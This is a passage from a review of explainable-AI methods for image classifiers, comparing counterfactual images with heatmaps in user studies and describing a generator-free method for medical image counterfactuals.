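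But the explanations stayed visible while people made their predictions, and a visible explanation can reveal the classifier's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) illustrates the problem with a bird detector whose heatmap marks the upper half of the image whenever the detector finds a bird and the lower half whenever it does not. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the detector's output perfectly without learning anything about how it recognises birds.

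A counterfactual X-ray can reveal the classifier's output in much the same way, because it always shows the opposite class. If the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted "healthy", and if they become clearer, "pneumonia". Participants received feedback after each of the 12 images, so they had a good chance to learn this rule. Zemni and colleagues avoided the problem in OCTET's user study by removing the explanations before the test.

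The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding, because people wrote them after the prediction task. Mertes and colleagues gave points for saying that the lungs were cloudy or clear. People shown counterfactuals scored higher, while people shown heatmaps often listed parts of the body such as the abdomen, the spine or the armpits.

Even so, the scoring assumes that the classifier used cloudiness. It probably did, since the pneumonia training images were labelled as showing opacity in the lungs, but nobody measured this as Sixt and colleagues did for the block animals. If the classifier also reacted to something outside the lungs, some heatmap users who mentioned other parts of the body may have been right but received no points.

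The result for trust is hard to count as a success, because participants saw a classifier that was wrong half the time and nothing in the procedure revealed this. Mertes and colleagues question whether the LIME group's trust was justified, since that group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did but predicted its decisions much worse, and the same question applies to all the participants.

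### How strong a comparison heatmaps are

The study had no group without explanations and none with a sorted set of example X-rays, so its results show only that people did better with counterfactuals than with heatmaps, not how much the counterfactuals helped. The choice of comparison can matter a lot. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment with the block animals, counterfactuals had an advantage of 52 percentage points over highlighted concepts but less than four over the grid.

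Heatmaps often help people no more than having no explanation. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found at least one benefit, 70% found at least one case where heatmaps had no effect, and 30% found at least one where they made people perform worse (one study can count towards all three). Heatmaps helped most clearly with detecting biases, and they did worse in 76% of the studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. Im and colleagues drew artificial heatmaps designed to point to the right answer. People using them chose the better of two models in 72–76% of cases, not significantly more than the 68% without any explanation, though the study was small. Heatmaps can also mislead people. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues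 (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, asked 40 people to compare heatmaps from a fair face recognition model and a biased one. With one biased model their choices were close to chance, and with another they picked the biased model 58% of the time.

### When there is no object to move

The X-ray results also limit the case for object-level edits. Pneumonia shows up as cloudy areas in the lungs, so the images differ in texture and cloudiness. Healthy and diseased lungs are in the same place and have much the same outline, and both images contain the same objects, such as the lungs, heart and spine. There is therefore no object to add, remove or move.

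Heatmaps did poorly here because the classifier has to use the same part of the lung whether or not it detects an opacity, so the highlighted area can be almost identical for both outputs. Mertes and colleagues believe their method has its greatest advantage in such cases and caution that it may do less well elsewhere. The advantage could be smaller on a street photograph, where the position of a car may decide the output.

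One could still treat the lung as an object and change only its appearance, as STEEX does with the cars in a street. But STEEX uses a single style code for each class, which would suit a lung that is cloudy throughout better than one with an infection confined to one corner. For images like these, the useful unit of explanation is probably a region together with a property that varies by degree.

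### Medical counterfactuals without a generative model

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues present a method that works on image regions without a generator. They object that using a GAN or a diffusion model means explaining one opaque model with another, so a reader can't tell which of the two a change comes from. Their method takes its material from images that the classifier has already labelled as diseased.

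For each of those images, a program called ReX first finds a small set of pixels that explains the label. It covers different parts of the image, checks which uncovered parts are enough to keep the label, and divides those parts further. A "sufficient" explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is covered. For a "complete" explanation, covering only those pixels must also change the label.

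To explain why the classifier called a brain scan healthy, the method then works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar scan with the label "tumour" and looks up the pixel values in that scan's explanation.
2. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either where the explanation was in the other scan or where the user chooses.
3. It moves every pixel value inside the rectangle one step towards the nearest value from the explanation and runs the classifier again.
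4. It continues until the label changes or the picture has changed too much, in which case it tries a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled disease-free. With complete explanations, the method changed the label of 85% of the scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and of 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. GANterfactual also changed the label of most brain scans, but its pictures were further from their originals, in L1 and L2 distance, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset were from each other. Its pictures also looked unusually alike, which suggests that the generator had learned one simple way to change the label. GANterfactual had far less data here, with fewer than 4,000 scans from 110 patients in total, compared with more than 10,000 training X-rays in the original study.

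The comparison gives better scores to small changes, and the smallest change that flips a label often depends on a quirk of one network. On the skin photographs, GANterfactual and a diffusion method succeeded more often when they could make larger changes. The new method also copies pixel values without copying their arrangement, so the altered patch has the brightness of a tumour but not necessarily its shape. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and labelling a patch that looks nothing like a tumour as "tumour" is a fault worth finding. Checking whether the same patch changes the output of a second classifier, as Bender and colleagues do, would help to separate general faults from the quirks of one network.

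Clinicians have not tested the method. Kelly and colleagues leave for future work whether doctors would find the pictures useful for auditing models.

There is little evidence from doctors about medical counterfactuals in general. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, only five of which used counterfactuals. They conclude that explanations based on examples, including counterfactuals, had the most consistently positive results, and they call the GANterfactual experiment the most rigorous of all. They also note that its 118 participants were not experts. The review was meant to cover evaluations by clinicians, but its total of 861 clinicians appears to include all 118.

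The heatmap studies in the same review show why tests with doctors are necessary. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a classifier's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.
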